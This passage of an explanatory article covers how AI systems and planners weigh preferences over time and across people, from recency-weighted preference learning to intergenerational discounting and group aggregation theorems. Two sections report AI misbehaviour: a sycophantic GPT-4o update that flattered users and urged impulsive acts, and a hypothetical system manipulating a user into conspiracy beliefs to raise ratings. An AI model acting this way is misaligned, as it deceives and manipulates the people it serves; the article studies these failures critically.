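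Their analysis suggests setting γ to 1 − √(B / (dT)), where T is the number of time steps, d is the number of features the model uses to score answers, and B is a limit on the total change in preferences. With eight features and 100 steps, γ should be 0.95 if B is 2 and 0.9 if B is 8. The designer therefore needs to know in advance how much people's preferences are likely to change.

Son and colleagues tested the method on data with artificial changes in preferences. In one test, one automated judge chose the preferred answers up to a certain date, and another chose them afterwards. The method predicted current preferences better than standard training did, by as much as 20% when most preferences had changed and the change was recent. In another test, opinions shifted gradually from those of people in the United States to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. Recency weighting predicted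 over 60% of the final preferences correctly, compared with around 55% for standard methods. When preferences didn't change, it did as well as standard training.

These results depend on how the researchers built the data. Every systematic difference between old and new answers was a real change, and the test counted the new answers as correct. Real people also contradict themselves because they are tired, distracted or undecided.

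Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, studied how often this happens with a difficult moral question. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Each patient was described by eight features, including the number of dependent children, the years of life the patient would gain and past violent crimes. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Every session had 60 comparisons, including the same six, each shown twice.

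When participants saw the same comparison again, they changed their answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. They were less consistent when the choice involved more trade-offs. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less the two models agreed, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

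They then divided participants at the median in two ways, by the consistency of their answers and by the consistency of their fitted models.

| Group | Participants | Change across sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Stable answers, stable model | 147 | relied on fewer features |
| Stable answers, changing model | 49 | relied on fewer features |
| Unstable answers, stable model | 55 | kept using many features in much the same way |
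| Unstable answers, changing model | 153 | used many features and kept changing their importance |

AI models trained to predict people's choices had error rates 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the last group than for the first. For the last group, a model trained on one session also usually became less accurate as more time passed. Whether recent answers should count for more depends on why people changed. People who relied on fewer features in later sessions may have worked out what they cared about, which would make their later answers better, or they may have been tired and stopped reading the whole description, which would make the earlier ones better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which from choices alone and should also ask people for their reasons.

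Whether a person's latest answer or their majority answer better reflects their current view depends on why their answers differ. Suppose someone answers the same question five times and slips at random 10% of the time. If their view never changes, the latest answer matches it 90% of the time and the majority answer 99% of the time. If their view changes after the third answer, the latest answer still matches their current view 90% of the time, but the majority answer matches it only 22% of the time.

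Asking the same question twice in one sitting, as this study did, can help estimate how often people slip, because few people change their moral views within minutes. If answers from different weeks disagree more often than answers from one sitting, there is some reason to give the newer ones more weight. The participants in the kidney study were members of the public who answered over days. Doctors might be more consistent, and people may change more over years.

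### When the system changes their minds

Even a real and lasting change of mind may be a poor guide if the system caused it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of a system that can show a user conspiracy theories. The user initially rates this at −100 but, once convinced, rates it at +100 every time. A system that maximizes the sum of the user's ratings will turn the user into a conspiracy theorist if it has at least three rounds. If it judges the whole trajectory by the user's final preferences, one round is enough.

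Carroll and colleagues call final-preference scoring a "carte blanche for influence incentives". Recency weighting has the same problem to a lesser degree, because it gives the most weight to the opinions that the system has had the longest time to influence.

Relying on the user's initial preferences has the opposite fault. A therapy chatbot that did so might keep encouraging unhealthy thoughts that a client endorsed at the beginning, even if the client would have come to question them. The researchers compare eight possible objectives and find problems with all of them. One of the most cautious lets the system act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. In the conspiracy example, only doing nothing passes this test.

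### Groups that leave

An average can rise because unhappy people have left. If 90 users rate a system 9 and 10 rate it 2, the mean is 8.3. If those 10 leave, the mean rises to 9, even though the system hasn't improved for anyone.

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) showed in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* how retraining can make this worse. Developers usually train a model to minimize its average loss, a measure of its errors, over the data they have. If that data comes from current users, a small group has little influence on the average and tends to get worse service. Some of its members then leave, so the group contributes less data and the next version serves it even worse.

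In their model, the number of users from a group in the next round is

current users × share who stay + newcomers,

where the share who stay falls as the group's loss rises. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups join every round, and the share who leave equals the error rate for their group. If the error rates settle at 2% for one group and 50% for the other, the groups level off at 50,000 and 2,000 members, because departures then equal arrivals. The average error rate among current users is only 3.8%, even though half of all newcomers face an error rate of 50%.

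A system that starts out fair can still become less accurate for one group. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups with equal numbers of newcomers and a classifier (a program that sorts cases into two categories) that was initially accurate for both. Chance differences in accuracy left one group slightly smaller, and retraining then favored the larger one. In most of the ten runs, accuracy for the smaller group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds.

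Whether a fair balance lasts depends on how much a gain for one group harms the other and how readily dissatisfied users leave. For example, a service might have to choose one setting for two groups of equal size, one that prefers −1 and one that prefers 1. If each person's loss is the squared distance from their preferred setting, a setting of 0 gives the lowest average loss. But if the share of users who stay falls exponentially with the loss, even a small imbalance in numbers moves the setting towards the larger group. More of the smaller group then leaves, and the setting keeps moving until it suits only the larger group.

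### Protecting a group nobody has identified

Developers often cannot apply the obvious remedy, minimizing the loss of the worst-served group, because they do not know which users belong to which group. Hashimoto and colleagues use distributionally robust optimization, which does not need this information. The developer chooses the smallest share of users that a group can make up and still be protected. The method then minimizes the highest average loss that can result from giving some users more weight than others, within a limit set by that share.

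The method ignores losses below a threshold and squares the amount by which other losses exceed it. With a threshold of 0.5, a user whose loss is 0.9 counts 16 times as much as one whose loss is 0.6, and a user whose loss is 0.4 doesn't count at all. The result is an upper limit on the average loss of any group that makes up at least the chosen share of users.

The target is the highest loss of any group in any round, so it combines maximin over people with maximin over periods. These are connected here because a group that does well enough in one round keeps enough members to influence the next. In the simulation, the method kept accuracy for the smaller group at about 80%.

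The researchers also tested autocomplete software on African-American English and Standard American English. They trained simple models on about 366,000 tweets, varying the share in African-American English from 10% to 90%. Paid online workers used the software to retype ten tweets in one of the dialects, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers entered these answers into their model of how groups grow and shrink. For the minority group, the robust method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share who would stay from 0.7 to 0.85, with a slight decline for the majority.

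If a constant number of people joined every round, that increase in retention would eventually double the size of the minority group. But the workers only said whether they would leave, and the researchers simulated everything that followed. The researchers also assigned each worker a dialect by giving them tweets to copy, so some workers may not have spoken their assigned dialect.

Hashimoto and colleagues advise against using the method for loans, criminal justice or admissions, where the people with the highest losses may not be those who have historically suffered discrimination. Someone could also manipulate it by submitting deliberately bad examples, because these look much like data from a badly served minority.

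An evaluator can guard against misleading averages more simply by following everyone who was present at the start. In the example with 100 users, keeping the last rating of each person who left would hold the mean at 8.3. This can be too harsh, since some people leave because they have what they came for. It helps to ask people why they left.

### The GPT-4o update

Immediate approval can also mislead before anyone has had time to leave. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

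The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also says that user feedback sometimes favors more agreeable answers and probably amplified the problem.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to release the update because of positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". It finished the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which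 took about a day.

In its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and overlooked how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. A thumbs-up records how someone feels about one answer at that moment, before they have acted on any advice. It resembles a recency-weighted score with γ = 0, which counts only the present.

OpenAI planned to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight. This should help when people come to regret following bad advice, but Carroll and colleagues' argument applies here too, because users may grow to like flattery. The company also committed to treating problems such as deception and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, based on testers' judgment, even when user trials look good.

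## Saving for later generations

When Bob joined ten days late, the system could make up for it because Alice was still there to go without. Nobody can compensate a generation after it has died, and people not yet born have no say in what the living leave them. As Klassen and colleagues mention, economists have considered how to combine the wellbeing of generations living at different times. Each period in their models is a generation, so combining periods also means combining people, as in a clinical trial. Many of these models have no last generation, though, whereas a trial has a last patient.

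### Ramsey's objection to discounting

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) asked how much of its income a nation should save. He assumed a community that lasts forever with a constant population, and added up its enjoyment over all time. He gave later enjoyments the same weight as earlier ones. He called discounting them "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination.

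The answer depends on "bliss", the highest level of utility (satisfaction) that the economy can reach or approach:

yearly saving × marginal utility of spending = bliss − current utility.

John Maynard Keynes suggested a simple way to derive the rule. If a family saves £300 a year, spending one pound more delays its progress towards bliss by 1/300 of a year, so it stays that much longer at its current level of satisfaction and has that much less time at bliss. The family should therefore save up to the point where the marginal utility of spending, meaning the extra satisfaction from one more pound, equals the satisfaction lost through the delay.

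In Ramsey's illustration, bliss is 8 and a family with £500 a year saves £300 of it. The remaining £200 gives the family a utility of 3 and a marginal utility of 1/60 per pound, so both sides of the equation equal 5. Ramsey admitted that this was far more than anyone would normally suggest saving.

Ramsey had seemed less concerned about the distant future in an earlier after-dinner talk to a private society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) reports the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's view that Ramsey was expressing a personal discount rate in the talk and a public one in the paper. The two rates can differ without contradiction, because caring little about one's own old age is no reason to care less about other people's lives.

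The paper also works out what follows from a constant discount rate. The table shows how much weight a benefit keeps at several rates, where γ = 1/(1 + rate).

| Yearly rate | γ | Weight after 100 years | Weight after 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 90% | 82% |
| 1% | 0.990 | 37% | 14% |
| 3% | 0.971 | 5% | 0.3% |
| 4% | 0.962 | 2% | 0.04% |

If the future is endless, the third column also gives the share of all weight that falls on the years after the first century. At a 4% discount rate, everyone who lives more than 100 years from now together gets 2% of the weight.

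A discount rate that starts high and falls later would leave distant generations more weight, but Ramsey saw that later generations might not follow a plan based on it. If planners in 1928 used a higher rate for the first 50 years, they would compare the years 2000 and 2050 at the lower rate. People alive in 2000 would compare those years at the higher rate and might abandon the plan. People living at the same time can disagree in the same way if their discount rates differ.

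### Koopmans's axioms

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, showed that a preference for earlier benefits can follow from conditions that do not mention it. He considered endless paths of consumption and assumed that a planner can give each one a score, with the scoring required to meet five conditions.

| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Continuity | A slight change to a path changes its score only slightly |
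| Sensitivity | A change to the first generation's consumption alone can change the score |
| No complementarity | What one generation has does not affect how the planner compares options for the others |
| Stationarity | Adding the same first period to two paths does not change which is better |
| Best and worst paths | No path scores higher than the best one or lower than the worst |

The argument is simplest when the score is a sum with one term per generation. By sensitivity and stationarity, some improvement, such as a rise from 2 to 3, adds to the score whichever generation receives it. If it always added the same amount, raising every generation from 2 to 3 would add an infinite amount, and the best path could not have a finite score. So the amounts must shrink over time, and by stationarity they shrink by a constant factor, which makes the score a discounted sum.

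*The Koopmans Axiomatization*, a page on the History of Economic Thought (HET) Website, treats sensitivity as both an ethical and a mathematical condition. Sensitivity prevents a planner from ignoring one generation's loss just because infinitely many others follow. Suppose a policy takes 1,000 units from the first generation and gives 0.001 to each later one. In an undiscounted sum, the gains equal the loss after a million later generations and keep growing. With γ = 0.99 per generation, all the later gains together are worth less than 0.1, so the policy fails.

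According to the same page, stationarity is the most debatable of the conditions. Under it, a planner who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow must also prefer one apple in 30 days to two in 31. A planner could reject this condition, but the next results show that equal treatment causes problems over an endless future even without it.

### Stern and Nordhaus

Climate economists have argued heatedly over how large the discount rate should be, because the costs of cutting emissions come early and many of the benefits come late. Nicholas Stern, who led a review of climate economics for the British government, discounted future wellbeing at 0.1% a year. William Nordhaus had used 3% in a 1994 study. Wellbeing a century from now gets 90% of the weight of present wellbeing at Stern's rate, and 5% at Nordhaus's.

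Stern's rate allows only for the possibility that humanity dies out. If the chance of extinction is 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving a century is 90%, so a benefit a century away has a 10% chance of reaching nobody. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick had already made an exception for this kind of uncertainty, although he thought that the value of people's happiness cannot depend on when they live. Extinction could justify a rate of 3% only if humanity had about a 5% chance of lasting another century.

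Nordhaus's reason, by contrast, was that the rates in a model should match the returns investors actually earn. If other investments return 5% a year and a climate project returns 2%, later generations would gain more from the other investments. This is a good reason to use market returns to compare projects, provided somebody makes the other investments and passes on the proceeds. It is a weaker reason to count later people's wellbeing for less, because market returns reflect what living people do with their own money, and people not yet born cannot take part in the market.

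Both economists also discounted future money because they expected later people to be richer. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019), the economist Partha Dasgupta gives the formula that combines the two kinds of discounting:

discount rate for consumption = δ + σg.

Here δ is the discount rate for wellbeing, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Stern and Nordhaus both set σ at 1, so an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. If consumption grows by 2% a year, the total discount rates are 2.1% for Stern and 5% for Nordhaus. Preventing $1 million of damage a century from now is then worth about $125,000 today at Stern's rate and $7,600 at Nordhaus's.

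Dasgupta tests these values, and those of a third economist, William Cline, in a simple economy where investment earns a return of r = 5% a year. The best share of output to save is (r − δ) / (σr).

| Economist | δ | σ | Share of output saved | Growth of consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline (1992) | 0 | 1.5 | 67% | 3.3% |
| Nordhaus (1994) | 3% | 1 | 40% | 2.0% |
| Stern (2007) | 0.1% | 1 | 98% | 4.9% |

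Dasgupta calls the 98% "outlandish", especially because it stays the same however poor the first generation is. The economists used much more complicated models, so this tests their ethical assumptions rather than their climate policies.

A higher σ also limits what the first generation gives up. Cline does not discount wellbeing, yet the saving rate is well below Stern's because σ is higher. At σ = 3 the saving rate would fall to 33%. A higher σ gives more weight to gains for poorer people, who in a growing economy are the earlier generations. For a fixed number of generations, the undiscounted sum with a given σ ranks paths in the same order as the p-mean with p = 1 − σ, so it moves towards maximin as σ rises.

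A high σ and a high δ both protect early generations, the first because they are poor and the second because they are early. If later generations turn out to be poorer, for example because of severe climate damage, a high σ favors them, while a high δ still favors the earlier ones. In a model where production depends on an exhaustible resource, Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal found in 1974 that any positive δ makes consumption fall towards zero in the best plan. Without discounting, consumption can rise indefinitely.

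Dasgupta concludes that nobody should settle the discount rate in advance. The better method, which he credits to Koopmans, is to see what different ethical assumptions imply in plausible economies and then judge the results.

### Why an endless sum fails

Equal weights cause a more basic problem if the future has no end. A path of 4, 4, 4, … and a path of 5, 5, 5, … both have an infinite total, so the totals cannot show that the second is better.

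There may also be no best plan. Dasgupta describes an economy that consists of a single cake, which never spoils or grows. If each extra slice matters less to someone who already has more, moving cake from a generation with a larger share to one with a smaller share always improves the plan. Only an equal division could not be improved this way, but dividing the cake equally among infinitely many generations gives everyone nothing, which is the worst possible plan.

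Ramsey avoided infinite totals by adding up how far each period falls short of bliss. A path with shortfalls of 4, 2, 1, ½, … has a total shortfall of 8, so it is better than a path with shortfalls of 6, 3, 1½, …, which has a total of 12. This works only if the paths approach bliss fast enough. If bliss is 10, a path that stays at 4 falls short by 6 every period and one that stays at 5 falls short by 5, so both totals are infinite and the method can't rank them.

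In the 1960s, Koopmans and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker developed a more general test, the overtaking criterion. It compares running totals, and one path is superior to another if its running total is at least as high at every date after some point. The path of 5s passes this test against the path of 4s. Other pairs have no winner:

| Path | Levels | Running totals |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, … | 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5, … |
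| B | 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, … | 0, 2, 2, 4, 4, 6, … |

The lead changes in every period forever, so the criterion ranks neither path above the other.

### Equal treatment without a formula

Economists have used four conditions to test whether a better rule could treat all generations equally and still rank every pair of paths.

| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Complete ranking | The rule can compare any two paths, and its comparisons never form a circle |
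| Equal treatment | Swapping the levels of two generations leaves the path exactly as good |
| Pareto | Raising one generation's level without lowering anyone else's makes the path better |
| Continuity | Very small changes to the generations' levels do not cause a sudden jump in the ranking |

Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, studied which sets of conditions lead to impatience. One result, which Diamond credits to Menahem Yaari, is that no rule can meet a particular set of four conditions, one of which is continuity. Continuity here treats two paths as close if the largest difference between them in any single period is small.

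Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that the other three conditions rule out a score even without continuity, which seems the easiest condition to give up because few people have strong moral views about jumps in a ranking. Under those three conditions, no formula can assign a number to every path so that better paths get higher numbers.

A proof needs only two levels of wellbeing, 0 and 1. List all the fractions between 0 and 1 and assign one generation to each. For any number r between 0 and 1, path r gives 1 to every generation whose fraction is below r and 0 to the rest. Raising one more generation from 0 to 1 improves the path, so its score must rise, leaving a gap between the two scores.

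If s is any number larger than r, path s has infinitely many more generations at 1 than path r, so it is also better than the improved path. If the extra generation is not one of those at 1 in path s, it can be swapped with one that is, and by equal treatment the swap makes no difference. The gaps for different values of r therefore never overlap. Each gap contains at least one fraction, so there would have to be as many fractions as values of r. This is impossible because the numbers between 0 and 1 are a larger infinity than the fractions.

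Lars-Gunnar Svensson showed in 1980 that a ranking without scores is still possible. His proof relies on the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians assume that infinitely many choices have been made without giving a rule for making them. In *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, Zame (2007) proves that some such assumption is unavoidable. Nobody can write down an explicit ranking and prove from the standard axioms of mathematics that it is complete, treats generations equally and respects Pareto. This holds even for a weaker form of Pareto, which applies only when every generation gains.

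Some rankings of this kind put one path strictly above the other in almost every pair. Greinecker and Nielsen show this in a correction to Zame, who had also argued that any such ranking must treat almost all pairs of paths as equally good. The correction leaves Zame's other results intact, and a planner would still have no way to find out in every case which path such a ranking favors.

Each usable rule violates at least one of the conditions. A discounted sum does not treat generations equally. The overtaking criterion is incomplete because it cannot rank every pair of options. A comparison of long-run averages is also incomplete, and it ignores a loss to any finite number of generations.

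### When the future has an end

All these impossibility results depend on an endless future. With a fixed, finite number of generations, the plain sum is finite and ranks every pair of paths. It also treats generations equally, rises whenever one of them gains and has no jumps. The cake has a best division too, equal shares. The Pontifical Academy of Sciences' *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* records that Koopmans found the same for optimal growth, where maximizing utility without discounting is possible only over a finite horizon. The vaccine deliveries, the trial of 100 patients and the ten dinners all have a last period, so none of these results prevents an evaluator from weighting their periods equally.

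Planning over a finite horizon still leaves open how much the first generation should give up for the others, and it adds the question of what to leave at the end. If a planner divides the cake among four generations and a fifth arrives, nothing is left for the fifth. Ramsey found that someone with a long but limited life should save at first and spend freely later, keeping only what they want to leave their heirs. Dasgupta observes that to leave the right amount, a planner has to judge what it will be worth to the people who come afterwards, and so has to consider the world beyond the horizon after all.

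Treating the date of humanity's end as uncertain can avoid the need to choose a final date. If humanity has a 0.1% chance of dying out each year, it can expect to last about 1,000 years, so a constant level of 4 has an expected total of about 4,000 and a constant level of 5 about 5,000. This is calculated like a discounted sum, with each year's weight equal to the chance that anyone will be alive then. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018) derive a utilitarian rule that treats people equally when the size of the population is uncertain. The expected total can still be infinite if the yearly risk of extinction falls towards zero quickly enough.

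### Maximin and a poor start

Maximin over generations needs no infinite sum, because it depends only on how well off the worst-off generation is. In 1974, Robert Solow worked out what it would mean for saving. If population and technology stay constant, the first generation should maintain the capital it inherits and add nothing. If the population grows, the first generation should invest just enough to provide capital for the additional people.

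Suppose an economy has 100 units of capital, which produce 5 units of goods per period. It can consume 5 forever. If the first generation consumed only 4 and invested the rest, every later generation could consume 5.05. Maximin ranks this plan lower because its lowest consumption is 4 rather than 5. If the economy started with 10 units of capital, the same rule would keep everyone at 0.5 forever, even though a few generations of saving could make their descendants much richer.

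In the four-period example, maximin also prefers 4, 4, 4, 4 to 3, 4, 8, 9, although the second path has an average of 6 rather than 4. It would give the first generation 1 unit less, the third 4 more and the fourth 5 more, but these gains do not count because the first generation would be the poorest.

Maximin is more demanding when an economy is using up its resources. A generation that burns oil has to leave enough machinery or other capital for its successors to live equally well without the oil. The rule therefore prevents consumption from falling towards zero, as it can under discounting in Dasgupta and Heal's model, but it does not require later generations to be better off than earlier ones.

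According to the HET Website's *Intertemporal Justice*, John Rawls knew about the problem and did not apply maximin to saving in this simple way. He proposed that people should balance what they could reasonably ask of their parents against what they would do for their children. This allows a poor generation to save but doesn't specify exactly how much. In a 1978 model by Edmund Phelps and John Riley, generations overlap, so young people who save can recover some of the benefit when they are old. Maximin then does not necessarily rule out saving.

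### Weight for the far future

Graciela Chichilnisky looked for a rule between discounting and exclusive concern for the far future. In *What Is Sustainable Development?* (1997), she wanted a way to value resources without underestimating the interests of the future. *Sustainable development* (2010) sets out two axioms that rule out dictatorship by either the present or the future.

The present dictates if, whenever one path is better than another, nothing that happens after some date could reverse the ranking. Discounted sums have this property when there is a limit on how good or bad a generation's life can be. The future dictates if changes to any finite number of early generations never affect the ranking, as with long-run averages. For paths that eventually settle at some level L, a simple rule that meets both axioms is

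θ(1 − γ)(x₁ + γx₂ + γ²x₃ + …) + (1 − θ)L,

where θ is between 0 and 1. The first part is the discounted score of an endless path, and the second gives a fixed weight to the far future. The table applies the rule to three paths with γ = 0.8 per generation and θ = ½.

| Path | First ten generations | All later generations | Discounted score | Long-run level | Chichilnisky's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
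| Spend | 6 | 2 | **5.57** | 2 | 3.79 |
| Steady | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | **4** |
| Sacrifice | 0 | 5 | 0.54 | **5** | 2.77 |

The path that leaves all later generations with 2 ranks highest under discounting, while the one that gives the first ten generations nothing ranks highest by long-run level. The steady path ranks highest under Chichilnisky's rule, although other values of θ would change the result. The rule doesn't treat generations equally, because its first part gives earlier ones more weight.

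It also has a practical fault. *A Mixed Bentham-Rawls Criterion for Intergenerational Equity* (Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long, 2007) points out that in many economic models no path is best under it. Suppose a community has 6 in every generation, but can carry out a reform that leaves one generation with 0 and gives every later one 7. Immediate reform has a discounted score of 5.6 and a long-run level of 7, which average to an overall score of 6.3. Waiting ten generations raises the overall score to 6.48, because the generation with 0 comes later and the long-run level is still 7. Each further delay raises the score slightly, but never reforming lowers it to 6. Every generation therefore has a reason to leave the reform to the next, and if they all do, it never happens.

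### Weight for the poorest generation

Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long replace the far-future term with the level of the worst-off generation. Their mixed Bentham-Rawls criterion takes its name from Rawls and Jeremy Bentham, a founder of utilitarianism. The published version, Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long (2009), describes it as a weighted average of the discounted sum and the utility of the least advantaged generation. With the discounted score on the original scale, the formula is

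θ × discounted score + (1 − θ) × min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ).

The flat path 4, 4, 4, 4 always scores 4. The score of 3, 4, 8, 9 depends on both γ and θ.

| γ | Discounted score of 3, 4, 8, 9 | Mixed score at θ = ½ | The growing path wins if θ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.33 | 3.67 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 5.71 | 4.36 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 6 | 4.5 | 0.33 |

With equal weights, the flat path scores higher at γ = 0.5 and the growing path at γ = 0.9. Unlike pure maximin, the mixed rule lets the first generation give up one unit if later generations gain enough and the planner does not discount their gains too heavily.

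If the planner uses a plain discounted sum, as in the original criterion, the effect of a given θ depends on the number of generations. The sum grows as generations are added, while the minimum stays on the scale of a single generation. At γ = 0.9, the sums are 13.8 for the flat path and 19.6 for the growing one, so the growing path scores higher when θ is above 0.15 instead of 0.37. A planner who kept the same θ and added more generations would give the poorest generation less and less protection.

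Later work supports the claim that the mixed rule reduces inequality. *The MBR intertemporal choice criterion and Rawls' just savings principle* proves that, under certain conditions, the best plan under this rule leaves a smaller gap between the poorest and richest generations than the best plan under discounting alone.

The mixed rule also rejects the spending path in the earlier table, scoring it 3.79 against 4 for the steady path. It gives the sacrifice path only 0.27, because the far future no longer has a weight of its own. In the reform example it has a clear best plan, which is never to reform. That plan scores 6, and any plan with the reform scores less than 3 at θ = ½. Never reforming spares one generation from having nothing, but leaves every later generation with one unit less than it would have had after the reform.

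## One assistant for a patient and an impatient person

An AI assistant that serves two people with different discount rates has to follow a single plan. Differences in patience are common even within a country. *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Pakhnin, 2021) cites a survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries in which differences within countries made up 86.5% of the variation in patience.

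Suppose an assistant manages a shared budget for Petra and Ivan. Every benefit goes to both of them, and they agree on how good it is. But for each step they wait, a benefit keeps 0.9 of its value for Petra and only 0.5 for Ivan. An obvious group score is the average of their discounted scores.

| Steps until the benefit | Petra's weight | Ivan's weight | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
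| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.125 | 0.427 |

The assistant can have 10 now or 13 one step later. Petra would wait, because the 13 is worth 11.7 to her, but Ivan would not, because it is worth 6.5 to him. Those two values average 9.1, which is less than 10, so the assistant takes the 10.

If the same choice is two steps away, the 10 is worth 5.3 and the 13 is worth 5.55, so the assistant plans to wait for the 13. Two steps later, it recalculates the averages as 10 and 9.1 and takes the 10 instead, even though nobody has changed their mind and nothing unexpected has happened.

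Economists call this time inconsistency. Petra and Ivan are each consistent because each discounts by a constant factor, so their choice between two options doesn't change with how far away both options are. Their average keeps a larger share of its value at each step: 0.70 over the first, 0.76 over the second and 0.81 over the third. This happens because Ivan's weight soon becomes so small that Petra's preferences decide how the pair ranks distant benefits.

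### Pitis's impossibility theorem

Other ways of combining the two scores have the same problem. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) sets out four axioms for an agent that serves several people or pursues several goals.

| Axiom | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Rational choice under uncertainty | The group ranks risky options by their expected value, as each person does |
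| Dynamic consistency | What the group wants today for tomorrow is what it will want tomorrow |
| Pareto indifference | If everyone is indifferent between two options, so is the group |
| Technical conditions | The method works for any individual preferences, and everyone's preferences can affect the result |

Pitis proves that no method satisfies all four if people's discount factors can differ. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that the first and third axioms require the group's value to be a weighted sum of the individual values, with weights w₁ for Petra and w₂ for Ivan. If two plans differ only from tomorrow onwards, a one-point difference in Petra's value tomorrow counts today as 0.9w₁, and a one-point difference in Ivan's counts as 0.5w₂. Dynamic consistency requires the group to discount tomorrow's weighted sum by a single factor γ, which would make these amounts γw₁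 and γw₂. γ would then have to equal both 0.9 and 0.5, which is impossible.

This argument uses the same w₁ and w₂ today and tomorrow. Pitis's way out is to let the weights depend on the past, by multiplying each person's weight by that person's own discount factor at every step. After two steps, Petra's weight is 0.81 and Ivan's is 0.25, or 0.764 and 0.236 when rescaled to add up to 1. The 13 is then worth

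13 × (0.764 × 0.9 + 0.236 × 0.5) = 10.47,

which is more than 10, so the pair keeps to its plan.

The assistant needs to store only one extra number per person, a weight. In reinforcement learning, a reward is called Markovian if it depends only on the current situation and action. The combined reward also depends on how much time has passed, so a standard system can't represent it unless the situation includes the stored weights.

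### Jackson and Yariv on collective choice

Economists had already found a similar conflict in cases without uncertainty. Jackson and Yariv's *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2011) assumes that everyone judges the same stream of benefits and discounts it by their own constant factor. It proves that if the group's score is smooth, respects unanimous preferences and is time consistent, the group's discount factor must be that of one member. If no two members share a factor, that member is a dictator, meaning that nobody else's preferences count.

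A compromise between 0.9 and 0.5 fails because the assistant can then overrule both people. Suppose the assistant uses 0.7 and considers a change that adds 48 now, subtracts 140 at the next step and adds 100 at the step after.

| Discount factor | Value of the change |
|---|---|
| 0.9 (Petra) | 48 − 126 + 81 = 3 |
| 0.5 (Ivan) | 48 − 70 + 25 = 3 |
| 0.7 (compromise) | 48 − 98 + 49 = −1 |

Petra and Ivan both want the change, but the assistant rejects it. This can happen with any compromise discount factor g. A change that adds g² now, subtracts 2g at the next step and adds 1 at the step after is worth (γ − g)² to someone with discount factor γ. This is zero for the assistant, which uses g, and positive for anyone with a different factor. Making the first gain slightly smaller therefore gives the change a negative value for the assistant, while Petra and Ivan still value it positively.

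The conflict can arise only when there are at least three periods. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) notes that when each option is a single benefit on a single date, like the 10 and the 13, any common discount rate between the lowest and highest individual rates preserves every preference that everyone shares.

Voting doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose three people with factors of 0, ½ and 1 vote on three streams of benefits.

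| Stream | Value at factor 0 | Value at factor ½ | Value at factor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

A majority prefers the second stream to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third. Jackson and Yariv show that majority voting produces such cycles whenever no majority shares a discount factor and the choice of streams is wide enough.

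Their theorem seems to rule out Pitis's solution, but it uses a stricter definition of consistency. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, separate three properties:

| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Time consistency | A plan that is best today is still best when the time comes |
| Time invariance | The group applies the same scoring rule at every date, counting from that date |
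| Stationarity | Koopmans's condition: moving two options equally far into the future does not change today's ranking |

Any two of stationarity, consistency and invariance imply the third. A group that takes different discount factors into account cannot be stationary, so it has to give up either consistency or invariance. Jackson and Yariv assume invariance and therefore lose consistency. Millner and Heal prove that a weighted sum of people's discounted scores is consistent exactly when the weights change as Pitis describes.

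This also affects how to read an experiment by Jackson and Yariv, in which participants chose between payments for other people who had been assigned different discount factors. About three quarters of the participants favored immediate benefits more strongly than distant ones, and fewer than 2% were time consistent by Jackson and Yariv's definition. In *Collective Intertemporal Choice* (2016), an earlier version of their paper, Millner and Heal object that participants made each choice only once and could not revise a plan. The experiment shows that the participants' choices were not stationary, but it does not show that they would have abandoned their plans.

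### What inconsistency costs

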